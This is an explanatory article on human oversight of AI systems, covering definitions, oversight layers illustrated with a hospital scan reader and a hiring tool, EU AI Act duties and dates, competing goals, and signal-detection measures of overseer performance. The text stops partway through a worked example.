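# Human Oversight of AI: Its Goals, Tasks, Overseers, Failures and Evaluation

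## What is human oversight of AI, and what are its parts?

Human oversight of AI means watching an AI system while it is in use and stepping in when it goes wrong. A radiologist who checks an AI's reading of a brain scan before signing the report may be exercising oversight, and so may a technician who checks every month for signs that a hiring tool scores some groups of applicants too low. The European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for the systems it classes as high-risk. Research on how human operators monitor automation in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production goes back decades.

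The phrase "human oversight" has never had one settled meaning. In the summer of 2025, researchers in computer science, psychology, philosophy and law spent a week on the problem at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science seminar centre in Germany. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, records the working groups' conclusions. A longer paper with a full framework followed in March 2026.

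### A working definition

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a "deliberate human activity" meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task to an acceptable level. One or more people monitor how the system runs and what it produces, and they intervene when professional judgment, an agreed criterion or a legal rule calls for it.

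"Deliberate" means that somebody has given a particular person the job, along with training and a place in the organisation. A nurse who happens to notice an odd result on an AI's screen is useful, but she is an overseer in this sense only if the hospital has made checking the results her duty. The word also excludes what Motahhare Eslami of Carnegie Mellon University called "everyday oversight" at the Dagstuhl seminar, in which ordinary users investigate an algorithm's failures and make them public. Such users often find harms that formal audits miss, but nobody has assigned them the work and they seldom have any power over the system.

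An overseer can intervene in several ways. The best known is the override, in which the overseer replaces the AI's output with her own decision. She can also halt a process, flag a case, escalate a decision, or have the system retrained or redesigned. All of these require her to understand when to act and to have the means to do so, so someone who can see faults but cannot act on them is not overseeing the AI.

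Gaube and colleagues consider oversight effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. A hospital could therefore employ ten overseers and document all their hours, yet still have ineffective oversight.

### Testing, ordinary use and control

Developers test systems before release. Oversight begins later and deals with the remaining risk, which is why the Dagstuhl group that worked on the definition called it the last layer of risk mitigation. The group excluded overseer training, interface design and good working conditions from the definition. Overseers need all of these, but they are not themselves oversight. Oversight and development are not fully separate, because an overseer who finds a recurring fault may send the system back to its developers for more training and testing.

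Ordinary use is harder to separate from oversight, since one person can be both user and overseer. Gaube and colleagues therefore treat user and overseer as roles, not individuals. The roles are close in their example of air traffic controllers, who work with AI predictions of where aircraft will go. Each time controllers accept or override a suggestion, that counts as oversight, because monitoring the system is part of their job. In another of their cases, a patient wears an insulin pump that sets its own doses. The patient is a real-time overseer, watching the glucose trend and able to give a manual dose or switch the automation off. However, Anne Lauber-Rönsberg, a legal scholar at TU Dresden, told the seminar that the EU's AI Act does not require private end-users to carry out oversight.

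Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, reviewed how writers on management and on AI use the words "control" and "oversight", and found that the usage is inconsistent and the words are sometimes interchangeable. They propose using "control" for operational measures that aim to prevent failures before or during the system's operation, such as a programmed limit, a sandbox, or a person who must approve each output. Oversight, in their definition, either happens after the event or belongs to policy and governance. It detects failures, repairs them, or gives an organisation reasons to avoid the next one, as incident reviews and liability rules do.

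Under this definition, a radiologist who approves each AI reading exercises human control rather than oversight, while a team that attacks a model before release to find its weaknesses (red-teaming) performs preventive oversight. Under the definition in Gaube and colleagues, the radiologist is overseeing and the red team is testing.

Part of this disagreement is only about labels, as Manheim and Homewood partly concede. They describe an automated production line with human inspectors at the end. A manager can treat the inspectors as overseers of the line or as one component of a larger system that includes people. They leave that choice to management, but ask that the organisation state clearly what the inspectors are for and how they achieve it. They also accept that preventive oversight needs control to have any effect, which is close to what Gaube and colleagues say about the means to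 intervene. For anyone who has to comply with the AI Act, Gaube and colleagues' definition is more convenient, because the Act requires oversight while the system is in use and includes the power to override or stop it.

### The five dimensions

A separate Dagstuhl working group, made up of Virginia Dignum of Umeå University and six others, divided the subject into five dimensions:

- the goals of oversight
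- its tasks
- the people who oversee, with their characteristics and skills
- the ways oversight fails
- how to evaluate it

The group also discussed proportionality, the idea that the amount and kind of oversight should suit the context of use. The group's published summary is one short paragraph that names the dimensions without defining them, so it works better as a list of questions than as a theory.

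The answers to these questions depend on each other, as a hiring case from Gaube and colleagues illustrates. A company asks applicants to record themselves answering interview questions. One module transcribes the recordings, and another, trained on 1,000 earlier applicants, scores each person's fit for the job from 0 to 100. Poor sound makes the transcripts less accurate, especially when the applicant's first language is not English. A bad transcript can lower the score.

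Suppose the goal is to assess each applicant accurately. The task is to check each recording for poor sound and transcription errors, and to disregard the score when the transcript is poor. A hiring manager with some training can do that. The most likely failure is that the manager has too little time, because there are many applicants. An evaluator would measure the share of bad transcripts the manager caught.

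If the goal is instead to prevent discrimination against a group, somebody has to compare scores across groups over time, because a pattern can't be seen in a single application. That takes a technician with a dashboard of fairness measures and a compliance officer to judge whether a reported gap is a fairness problem. The manager's catch rate is almost useless for judging how well these two do their work. When Gaube and colleagues wrote out the roles and decision thresholds for this case, they also found a new risk, that responsibility would diffuse across two formally designated overseers, each of whom could leave a problem to the other.

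Proportionality affects all of this. A firm with thirty applicants a year could have one person watch every recording and might not need the dashboard, but one person could not watch every recording from thirty thousand applicants.

### The layers, and a hospital

Gaube and colleagues distinguish the work done with an AI system, which they call the task layer, from the work of overseeing it, which they call the oversight layer. The task layer contains the task, the AI system, any people who use it, and the rules and routines they work under. The oversight layer similarly contains an oversight task, the people assigned to it, the tools that help them, and the organisation around them. Information passes from the task layer to the overseers, who assess the risk and decide whether to intervene.

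In a made-up example, a hospital uses an AI to read 1,000 head scans a day for bleeding inside the skull, and the AI gets 5% of them wrong. That is 50 wrong readings a day, some missed bleeds and some false alarms, mixed in with 950 correct ones. The roles below, though, come from a case that Gaube and colleagues worked out for head CT, the cross-sectional X-ray scan that emergency departments use for suspected strokes and head injuries.

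In the task layer, the aim is to find acute bleeding quickly and report it. The AI highlights suspect regions, gives a probability of bleeding, and moves worrying scans up the reading list. Radiologists interpret the images and sign the reports, and emergency doctors act on them. The layer also includes the hospital's scanning protocols, its image archive and its targets for reporting time. A missed bleed can delay surgery, and a false alarm can lead to unnecessary treatment.

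Gaube and colleagues argue that the oversight layer usually has to be divided further, into at least three kinds of oversight. In the hospital they look like this:

| Kind of oversight | Who does it | What they watch | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The radiologist reporting the scan | Each AI reading, compared with the images and the patient's history | Ignore or override the reading, get a second opinion, escalate the case |
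| Systemic | Senior radiologists, clinical safety staff, system designers | Alert rates, clusters of overrides and incident reports over weeks or months | Restrict or suspend the AI, change protocols or training, have the model retrained |
| Compliance | Compliance officers, regulators, accreditation bodies | Audit findings, reports of harm, signs of use outside the approved purpose | Demand retraining, restrict use, impose sanctions, withdraw certification |

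The reporting radiologist belongs to both layers because she uses the AI to do her job and is also the person who is supposed to catch its mistakes.

Suppose the hospital changes its scanner settings and the AI starts to miss small bleeds. A radiologist spots one and corrects that patient's report. To her, it looks like another of the day's 50 errors. A clinical safety officer who reviews a month of overrides can see that they cluster from the date of the change. The hospital's radiology governance committee might then limit the AI to patients for whom it still performs well, or the clinical lead might suspend it for the affected uses and report the fault to the vendor. A compliance officer checks whether the AI still performs as certified and can insist on retraining.

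Without the monthly review, the radiologists would go on correcting the same fault one patient at a time. But the hospital could not rely on the review alone, because patients would come to harm while the figures built up. Staff in the two layers also have to communicate, because a radiologist cannot retrain a model and her report of a suspicious pattern is of little use unless it reaches someone who can.

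The boundaries between these types of oversight are not always clear. Gaube and colleagues at one point describe compliance oversight as real-time monitoring, but in their own hospital case it consists of periodic audits and responses to serious incidents. The second description is more realistic. Compliance oversight then differs from systemic oversight mainly in its standard, which is formal legal and contractual obligations rather than clinical safety and performance.

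### "In the loop" and "on the loop"

Discussions of oversight often use two older phrases. Lauber-Rönsberg explained at Dagstuhl that a human *in the loop* approves the AI's output, while a human *on the loop* monitors the AI's decision process and can intervene. In the hospital, a radiologist is in the loop if they must sign each report before it leaves the department, and on the loop if the AI reorders the reading list by itself while they watch and can change the order.

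Both phrases describe a person's role in individual decisions, so they mostly cover real-time oversight. The safety officer who reviews a month of overrides is neither in the loop nor on it. Manheim and Homewood use another label, "human-after-the-loop", for people who get involved after a decision has taken effect.

Neither phrase guarantees that the person has any influence. Manheim and Homewood warn that someone whose job is to approve a predetermined computation supplies only "a veneer of human oversight". The organisation has added that person to meet a requirement, and has not designed the system to use their judgment. An overseer on the loop must understand what is happening and act before the harm occurs, which is impossible with a car's fuel injection because it runs too fast. For slower systems, such as medical infusion pumps or an aircraft's automatic flight guidance, designers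 usually combine fixed limits on the machine with continuous human monitoring. Even then, miscommunication and alert fatigue (the dulling effect of too many alarms) lead to failures.

Some arrangements fit neither phrase well. The Dagstuhl group on autonomous driving considered a remote operator who looks after a fleet of vehicles without watching any of them continuously. The vehicles call the operator when a situation becomes critical but make the time-critical decisions themselves. "On the loop" is probably the nearer label, but it barely describes how the operator, interrupted during other work, is to find out what is happening around a car several kilometres away.

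### What the EU AI Act requires

The Act divides the duty of oversight between providers and deployers. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name (definition quoted on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* page). A *deployer* uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use (definition quoted by the German technology association VDE). In the example, the company that makes the scan reader is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

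Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, mostly sets duties for the provider. The provider must design a high-risk system, including suitable interface tools, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in intended use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse. The provider builds some oversight measures into the product and identifies others in advance for the deployer to carry out. Both kinds must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. Some biometric identification systems also require separate confirmation by two people.

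Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- (a) understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that they can detect and address anomalies and unexpected performance
- (b) remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too heavily
- (c) interpret the output correctly, with the tools and methods available
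- (d) decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
- (e) intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The maker of the scan reader would have to tell radiologists that the tool does badly on, say, scans blurred by movement or taken after surgery. The maker would also have to let them sign a report that contradicts the AI, and give the hospital a way to turn the tool off without losing any scans from the reading list.

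The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the duties of deployers, who must use the system according to its instructions and assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers can decide how to organise their own staff for this. They must also monitor the system's operation. If they have reason to think that it presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, they must suspend it and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. They must report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider. In most cases, they must keep the system's automatic logs that are under their control for at least six months.

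So the deployer's duties go beyond the radiologist and her power to override the system. Logs and continued monitoring provide the information needed for systemic oversight, and the reporting duties support compliance oversight, although the Act does not use those terms. Lauber-Rönsberg noted that the Act gives little detail about technical design and places the main responsibility on the provider, who must decide which oversight measures are appropriate. Neither article specifies how many of the 50 daily errors an overseer should catch.

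As of December 2026 these duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, postponed them. The lawmakers' reasons were that technical standards were late and that national authorities had been slow to set up their governance and assessment arrangements. There are now two dates, which the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* announcement puts in plain terms and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* repeats:

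- **2 December 2027** for stand-alone high-risk systems, meaning those in the Act's list of sensitive uses (Annex III), which includes recruitment
- **2 August 2028** for high-risk systems embedded in products that already have their own EU safety laws (Annex I)

The hiring tool falls under the earlier date. The scan reader would fall under the later one if it counts as high-risk, because medical device law is listed in Annex I. Whether it counts as high-risk depends partly on whether device law requires an outside body to assess the product. The amendment also allows the Commission to limit particular duties under the Act where device law already gives equivalent protection.

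The high-risk rules apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private hospital that buys its scan reader in 2027 could use it for years without Article 14 or Article 26 applying, as long as the vendor doesn't significantly redesign it. Medical device law would still apply.

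## What is oversight supposed to achieve?

People who call for human oversight often want it to do more than reduce risk, the goal set by the AI Act. In the Dagstuhl report by Langer and colleagues, Anne Lauber-Rönsberg lists risk mitigation, trustworthy AI, human agency and autonomy, human-centred AI, and accountability as goals, and points out that the Act's concept of oversight is much narrower. Managers add technical and business goals. In *Human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Salgado-Criado treats oversight as a way to meet these as well as safety, ethical and legal goals, and considers it necessary whatever the application's level of risk.

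Six goals cover most of what people ask for:

- reducing harm
- making decisions more accurate
- preventing discrimination
- respecting the dignity and autonomy of the person affected
- making sure that somebody is accountable
- making a decision legitimate, or at least open to challenge

Some of these goals sound alike but are different. Suppose that the 50 wrong readings a day in the example hospital consist of 10 missed bleeds and 40 false alarms. A radiologist who catches only the missed bleeds raises accuracy from 95% to 96% and removes most of the danger. One who catches only the false alarms raises accuracy to 99% but leaves all 10 bleeds undetected.

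### Nine roles for a person

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, complain that policymakers who put a person into an automated decision rarely explain what the person is for. The three American law professors identify nine possible roles, most of them easy to recognise from ordinary life:

| Role | What the person is there to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix wrong outputs, fit them to the individual case, or counter bias | A doctor adjusts a risk estimate that assumes blood transfusions, because the patient is a Jehovah's Witness |
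| Resilience | Take over or shut the system down when it malfunctions | A pilot takes the controls when the autopilot puts the plane into a dive |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | An official explains why a prisoner was refused parole |
| Dignitary | Protect the dignity of the person affected | A judge, not a program, decides a sentence |
| Accountability | Answer for the outcome | A physician makes the final decision after reading the software's advice |
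| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risks | A reviewer's presence lets an agency tick a box |
| Friction | Slow the system down | A person has to approve each high-speed trade |
| "Warm body" | Keep a job in human hands | A driver stays in an automated truck because a union insists on it |
| Interface | Help other people use the system | A tax adviser enters a client's details into a program |

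One person can fill several of these roles at once, and Crootof and colleagues don't claim that the list is complete. Not all nine roles are oversight as Gaube and colleagues define it. For example, a tax adviser who only types in figures is not watching for risks, and a driver who is there to preserve a job doesn't have to do anything.

Most people think of oversight as a way to correct a system's errors, and a case in Michigan shows what can happen without it. The state's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to find benefit fraud. MIDAS flagged people and sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them never checked. If they didn't answer, it charged them with fraud and began to take money from their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. An audit later found that 93% of these fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. After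 a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

This is not a controlled comparison, since the reviewed cases may have differed from the others, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the reviewers helped. Still, nearly half of the accusations in the reviewed cases were false, so it is hard to call those decisions a success. Michigan's settlement guaranteed that a person would review every case, which is much easier than ensuring that the decisions are correct.

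The powers and knowledge an overseer needs depend on the role. An overseer who corrects errors must be able to change the result. If the role is to justify decisions, the overseer has to understand how the system reached them, but Crootof and colleagues argue that this person doesn't need the power to change them. A regulator who hasn't chosen between these roles can easily end up with an official who can explain a mistake but not correct it.

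People can also give one goal for oversight while pursuing another. Professionals who want to keep their jobs have a reason to argue that they catch errors, and sometimes they do. But if accuracy were the only concern, a regulator could instead require a better algorithm, which might eliminate those jobs. Crootof and colleagues want people to say openly when the purpose is to protect jobs, so that others can debate the drawbacks, but they don't object to that purpose in itself.

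### The case for putting risk first

One way to deal with so many goals is to pick a main one and judge oversight by it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) do this in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They reason that oversight should be useful, so its effectiveness should depend on how well it achieves its objective, which they take to be risk mitigation.

Sterz and colleagues base part of their case on the AI Act. Article 14(1) requires effective oversight, and Article 14(2) sets the aim of reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Reading the two together, they argue that oversight measures are effective in the Act's sense only if they can reduce those risks, at least to some minimum level.

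Sterz and colleagues also expect that focusing on risk will do little damage to the other goals. To avert a risk, an overseer has to know about it, have a way to avert it, and be in control of what she does. Philosophers commonly set much the same conditions for holding a person morally responsible for an outcome. So an organisation that equips its overseers to reduce risk also goes a long way towards making it fair to hold them responsible for what happens. For the remaining objectives, including accuracy, trust and human autonomy, Sterz and colleagues say only that they see no inherent conflict at first sight, and leave the discussion for elsewhere.

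That is a modest claim, and the broad legal idea of risk makes it easier to defend. Discrimination and affronts to human dignity both violate fundamental rights, and the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights calls dignity the foundation of all the rights in the EU Charter. If these violations all count as risks, nearly every goal on the list becomes a kind of risk reduction.

But the broad reading is true mostly by definition. Crootof and colleagues, writing about the 2021 draft of the Act, found it odd that lawmakers had used product safety methods to address harms to fundamental rights. They concluded that the draft's oversight requirement mixed corrective and dignitary goals, and the final Act keeps the same formula of health, safety and fundamental rights. An engineer can estimate how often a scan reader misses a bleed, but it is much less clear how to estimate the probability and severity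 of an indignity, or how many indignities would outweigh a missed bleed. According to Langer and colleagues, the Dagstuhl group on legal challenges decided that any threshold for "sufficient" oversight requires a normative judgment. That judgment is still needed when everything is called a risk, though it may be harder to notice.

### Goals that count without any gain in accuracy

The best test of whether reducing risk is the main goal of oversight is a case where the human adds no accuracy. Crootof and colleagues imagine a criminal sentencing algorithm that predicts reoffending better than a judge could, though they call this "an immense if". They think there might still be good reason to keep the judge at the centre of the process, because of the defendant's dignity and the value of hearing reasons from a human being. France already bans automated decisions in its courts.

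They distinguish a strong and a weak version of the argument from dignity. In the strong version, a human decision-maker shows respect simply by being human, while a machine that makes an important decision about someone treats them as an object and reduces them to what the legal scholar Lee Bygrave called their "data shadow". In the weak version, the human matters because of what he or she does. A judge can hear about circumstances that the data left out, and the defendant can challenge a description that someone else wrote. This also supports the defendant's autonomy, since people who have no say in how others describe them have less control over their own lives.

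Tal Zarsky, another legal scholar, called the strong version "neo-Luddite" and "anachronistic". Another problem is a judge who only reads out a sentence chosen by a computer. A human took part in that decision, but it is hard to see how the defendant received any more respect than if the computer had decided alone. Under the weak version, the failure is that the judge didn't listen. An organisation can also check whether the judge listened, so the weak version is probably more useful for designing oversight.

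The weak version still doesn't rest on accuracy. A defendant may reasonably want a hearing even if hearings don't change the average error rate. But there is a limit to how much accuracy anyone should give up for this. If the judge's extra mistakes keep people in prison who would not have reoffended, those people are harmed and lose dignity too. Crootof and colleagues describe trading accuracy for dignity as "debatably worthwhile", which seems about right. They also stress that the answer varies with the setting. Dignity gives no reason to have a human decide whether to intercept an incoming missile, and little reason to have one predict which sewers need repair.

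Legitimacy raises a similar problem, because a person can make a decision look better without making it better. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Ezra Waldman, which found that people considered a legal decision less legitimate as AI took a larger part in it. Their views depended far more on whether someone had gathered the data for that particular decision or a third party had aggregated it. An agency could respond by hiring a sympathetic official to invent plausible reasons for whatever the system had decided. People might accept more of the decisions, but they would lose the real benefit of an explanation, which is help in deciding whether to accept the outcome or fight it. French administrative law sets a better standard by requiring an explanation of the algorithm's own grounds.

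A person can fairly be held accountable for a final decision if they have the power, information, judgment and time to make it. Blaming someone who lacks these only looks like accountability.

Reducing risk is still usually the first goal of oversight. It is clearly the right one in the hospital, where a patient with a possible bleed mainly needs a quick, correct reading. But in a court or a benefits office, an evaluator who measured only errors would miss part of the reason for having a person there.

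### Three standards of success

People who agree that oversight should reduce harm can still disagree about how much an overseer has to achieve. Gaube and colleagues set out three standards, which they describe as increasingly demanding.

*Handover* means that a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of what it can do. If the hospital's scan reader crashes or reports that it cannot process a scan, a radiologist reads the images unaided. Handover succeeds if patients still get their results in time. The 50 readings a day that the AI gets wrong without any sign of trouble do not affect whether handover succeeds.

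*Error detection* means noticing that an output is inadequate and deciding whether to override it. For this goal, the 50 wrong readings do matter. Suppose a radiologist corrects 40 of them but, because she distrusts the AI in general, also changes 60 of its 950 correct readings to wrong ones. The hospital now sends out 70 wrong readings a day, 20 more than if it had used the AI alone.

*Synergy* means that the overseer and the AI together outperform either one alone. To achieve it, the overseer has to intervene when the AI is wrong and leave it alone when it is right. Suppose an AI misreads 50 of 1,000 scans, and a radiologist working without it would misread 40. If she catches 30 of the AI's errors but wrongly changes 25 correct readings, 45 errors remain. That is fewer than the AI would make alone but more than she would, so the hospital would get better readings by switching the AI off.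 If she catches 40 errors and wrongly changes only 10 correct readings, 20 errors remain and the pair has achieved synergy. Research on whether people manage this in practice has produced mixed results.

The order of difficulty isn't strict. A driver who has two seconds to take over from a failing car may have a harder job than a clerk who has all afternoon to find a mistake in a form. A hospital may also reasonably settle for less than synergy, for instance if the AI makes reading so much faster that patients with bleeds reach surgery sooner. But it shouldn't use evidence for one standard to claim success by another. A working stop button, for example, is evidence about handover but doesn't show whether anyone will notice a wrong reading.

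All three standards concern performance and harm. A judge could fail every one of them and still have given the defendant a fair hearing.

### When the goals conflict: a hiring tool

A person with several goals may have to fail at one to succeed at another. Sterz and colleagues describe a human resources manager who must both guard against unfairness and invite only the best candidates to interview. If the only way to correct an unfair result is to invite people who look less suitable, she cannot do both. In the hiring case in Gaube and colleagues, the manager is responsible both for completing the task quickly and for following discrimination law.

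Suppose a company has 200 applicants and 20 interview places. The AI's 20 highest scores average 88. A warning tool reports poor sound on 40 recordings, so the AI may have scored those applicants too low.

The company judges its manager on how fast she produces a shortlist and on the average score of the people she invites. If she accepts the AI's top 20, she finishes in half an hour with an average of 88.

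Instead, she does the oversight and watches the 40 doubtful recordings, which takes nearly seven hours at ten minutes each. Five of these applicants gave excellent answers, although their scores average only 62. She invites them in place of the five lowest-scoring people on the original list, who average 82, and the shortlist's average falls to 83. She has found the failure she was there to find, but by both of the company's measures her work has got worse. Gaube and colleagues warn about such incentives, where productivity targets reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. After one or two bad appraisals, a sensible manager would probably stop watching the recordings.

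In this version the conflict is smaller than it appears, since the five applicants looked less suitable only because the AI's score was wrong. Inviting them was both the fairer and the more accurate choice, and the obstacle was the company's decision to treat the score as the measure of a good candidate. The company could fix much of the problem by dropping that measure and allowing a day for the checks.

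The case is harder if the sound is perfect and the scores predict job performance quite well, but one group scores lower because its members have had fewer chances to gain experience. Crootof and colleagues include this situation in the corrective role, since an output can be statistically accurate and still reflect a bias that society rejects. Inviting more people from the group may then lower expected job performance, and the law may limit how the company can do it. The manager can't resolve this conflict by watching the recordings more carefully, so the company has to decide, with legal advice, which goal takes priority before she opens the first one.

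Gaube and colleagues rank the goals in their air traffic case, where safety is primary and smooth traffic flow is secondary. They don't rank the goals in their hiring case, so overseers intervene according to their training, duties and discretion. In practice, overseers may prioritize whatever their manager measures.

For the same shortlist, each goal would count something different as success:

| Goal | What would count as success |
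|---|---|
| Reducing harm | Fewer suitable people lose an interview because of a bad transcript |
| Accuracy | The people invited are better at the job than those the AI or the manager would have chosen alone |
| Preventing discrimination | Equally suitable applicants have the same chance of an interview, whatever their first language |
| Dignity and autonomy | Each applicant gets real consideration from a person, and a chance to correct a false picture |
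| Accountability | A named manager had the time, information and power to change the list, and answers for it |
| Legitimacy and challenge | Rejected applicants learn the true reasons and can have the decision reconsidered |
| Speed (a business goal) | The company fills the job quickly |

The manager who spent seven hours on the doubtful recordings did well at reducing harm, and probably at improving accuracy and reducing discrimination. She did less for dignity, since she never watched the other 160 recordings. If she now wrote to all 180 rejected applicants with honest reasons and an offer to reconsider them, she would serve legitimacy, even if the shortlist stayed the same.

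## What does an overseer have to do?

An overseer has to monitor for signs that something may be wrong, assess the risk, decide how to respond and intervene. Gaube and colleagues describe these four steps as a cycle. It starts again after an intervention because the situation has changed and the overseer needs to find out whether the intervention helped.

### The oversight cycle

Suppose the hospital's AI reports no bleeding on a scan. The radiologist *monitors* by comparing that reading with the images, the patient's history and any earlier scans, and she sees a faint bright patch that the AI did not highlight. To *assess the risk*, she considers how likely the patch is to be blood, what would happen to the patient if it were left untreated, and how far she trusts her own eyes at the end of a long shift. She then *decides* whether to accept the reading, look again, ask a colleague or override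 it. If she overrides it, she *intervenes* by changing the report and phoning the emergency doctor.

The clinical safety officer goes through the same steps more slowly, with a month of overrides instead of a single scan. If the governance committee then limits the AI to certain patients, the next month's figures will show whether that worked.

Not intervening is also a decision, and it is the right one for most of the 1,000 scans. This makes oversight hard to observe from outside, because a radiologist who studied a reading and agreed with it may leave the same record as one who signed it without looking.

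Monitoring may cover all outputs or only a sample, and it sometimes starts only when an affected person asks for it, as Anne Lauber-Rönsberg notes in the Dagstuhl report by Langer and colleagues. The remote operator of a fleet of driverless cars waits for a car to request help. The car therefore does part of the monitoring, and if it fails to recognise a dangerous situation, the operator may never learn of it. AI agents act over many steps, so a check of the finished output may come too late. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues for supervising agents while they are still working.

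### What monitoring requires

Gaube and colleagues name three preconditions for successful monitoring. The right information must be available, and the overseer must notice it and interpret it correctly.

Information is available only if it reaches the overseer in time. A radiologist may need last year's scan to tell a new bleed from an old scar, and her skill cannot replace a scan held in another hospital's archive. A hiring manager who sees only a score from 0 to 100 cannot tell that it is based on a garbled transcript. Logs, confidence estimates and alerts can supply information, but it may arrive late or be scattered across several systems.

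Whether an overseer notices a problem depends on the screen as well as the person. A busy radiologist will probably overlook a warning that movement has blurred the scan if it appears in small grey type beside ten other messages. Clear displays help, and so does training in which cues matter.

Interpretation is the last step. The radiologist sees that the AI has highlighted a bright spot and has to decide whether it is blood or a harmless calcium deposit, which the AI can wrongly flag as blood. Her answer depends on her experience, what she expects to find and how serious she thinks a mistake would be. Gaube and colleagues suggest giving overseers clear standards for what counts as a problem and telling them how their earlier cases turned out.

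*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) shows how these steps can fail separately. In its experiment, 36 programmers worked with a coding agent that produced correct code, code that visibly failed, or code with a silent defect. Those who missed the silent defects were often very confident. They ran generic checks, failed to produce evidence that would have exposed the defect, or had the evidence and misread it. The availability of evidence therefore depends partly on the overseer's own effort, since the overseer may have to run the test that produces it. Clearer displays would do little for overseers who never run the right test, and those who misread results need more than better tests.

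### What intervention requires

An overseer can intervene only if she is able to act and a workable action exists. Her ability to act depends on her authority, skills, willingness to act, understanding of the situation, and coordination with anyone who shares the job.

Whether an action is feasible depends on the circumstances. A radiologist may have the authority to stop using a faulty AI, but at three in the morning, with 200 scans waiting and no other way to sort them, stopping it might delay more patients than the fault would harm. Gaube and colleagues list several factors that affect feasibility, including how often the overseer would have to take the action, how much effort and money it takes, how urgent the problem is, and what harm the intervention itself could do. Frequency matters because an overseer who can easily arrange one second opinion a day would find it nearly impossible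 to arrange a hundred.

Some actions seem available to an overseer but have no effect. Sterz and colleagues call these "pseudo-options", and their examples are a stop button that doesn't work and a workplace that ignores the person's actions by default. How much power an overseer needs depends on the use. Sterz and colleagues suggest that the overseer of a factory robot might need a stop button or manual controls, while for an AI that assesses university applications, it might be enough that the overseer can disregard its output and report problems to the provider.

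An overseer can deal with an error only if all five preconditions hold for it. If each precondition held for 90% of the errors that met the previous ones, the overseer would deal with only 59% of all errors.

### From correcting one output to withdrawing the system

The cases that Gaube and colleagues worked out include a wide range of interventions. In rough order of reach, an overseer or an organisation can:

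- ignore, correct or adjust one output, as when an air traffic controller changes part of a route that the AI suggests
- get more evidence first, such as a second opinion on a scan or a finger-prick test to check an insulin pump's glucose reading
- warn colleagues or escalate the problem to someone with more authority
- switch off one function or the whole system, and go back to working by hand
- restrict the system to the uses or patients for which it performs well
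- change the work around it, including protocols, staff training and the design of alerts
- recalibrate, retrain or redesign the AI
- suspend it, or withdraw its approval

Larger interventions take more time and call for more evidence. An overseer can correct a report in moments, and one wrong reading is a good reason to do so. Retraining a model can take months, and a single wrong reading hardly ever justifies it.

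Stopping the system isn't always the safe choice. If air traffic control software fails, the aircraft in flight still have to land, so many organisations keep a basic backup with just enough functions to land them all. The Dagstuhl group on hiring found it hard to define a "safe state" for systems that don't work in real time. For example, a company that stops its hiring tool halfway through a round will have judged some applicants by AI and others by hand. In the hospital, switching off the scan reader puts the reading list back in order of arrival, and a patient with a bleed may wait behind twenty patients without one.

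Retraining a model to fix one mistake can introduce new ones. In air traffic control, a changed system often has to run in simulation for several weeks without an incident before controllers use it.

### Monitoring as signal detection

Some wrong outputs look fine and some correct ones look suspicious, so an overseer monitoring an AI has to decide how suspicious an output must look before treating it as wrong. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose that researchers study this decision with signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to describe how people detect physical signals such as a faint tone. In their proposal, the signal is an error by the AI, and both inaccurate and unfair outputs count as errors.

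There are four possible results:

| | Overseer flags the output | Overseer accepts the output |
|---|---|---|
| AI output is wrong | Hit | Miss |
| AI output is right | False alarm | Correct rejection |

A "false alarm" in this table is the overseer's mistake. The rest of this section uses "false bleed" for the AI's mistake of reporting a bleed that isn't there.

The model assumes that every output gives the overseer some amount of evidence that it is wrong. Wrong outputs give more on average, but the amounts vary, so those for wrong and right outputs form two overlapping bell curves. The overseer flags an output when the evidence passes a threshold.

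Two numbers describe the overseer. *Sensitivity*, written d', is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, and measures how well the overseer tells wrong outputs from right ones. The *criterion*, written c, is the position of the threshold. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the usual formulas:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)] / 2

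The function z turns a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is about 0.84 and z(10%) is about −1.28. A criterion (c) of 0 lies midway between the two curves. An overseer with a positive c needs more evidence before flagging anything, while one with a negative c flags readily.

Measuring both numbers matters because a hit rate alone says very little. Someone who flags every output catches every error, and is useless.

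### A radiologist who catches 80% of the errors

Of the hospital's 1,000 daily readings, 50 are wrong and 950 are right. Suppose the radiologist flags 80% of the wrong readings and 10% of the right ones. Suppose also that flagging a wrong reading corrects it and flagging a right one makes it wrong.

She fixes 40 of the 50 errors and leaves 10. But she also makes 95 of the 950 correct readings wrong, so the hospital now sends out 105 wrong readings a day, more than double the original 50. Accuracy falls from 95% to 89.5%.

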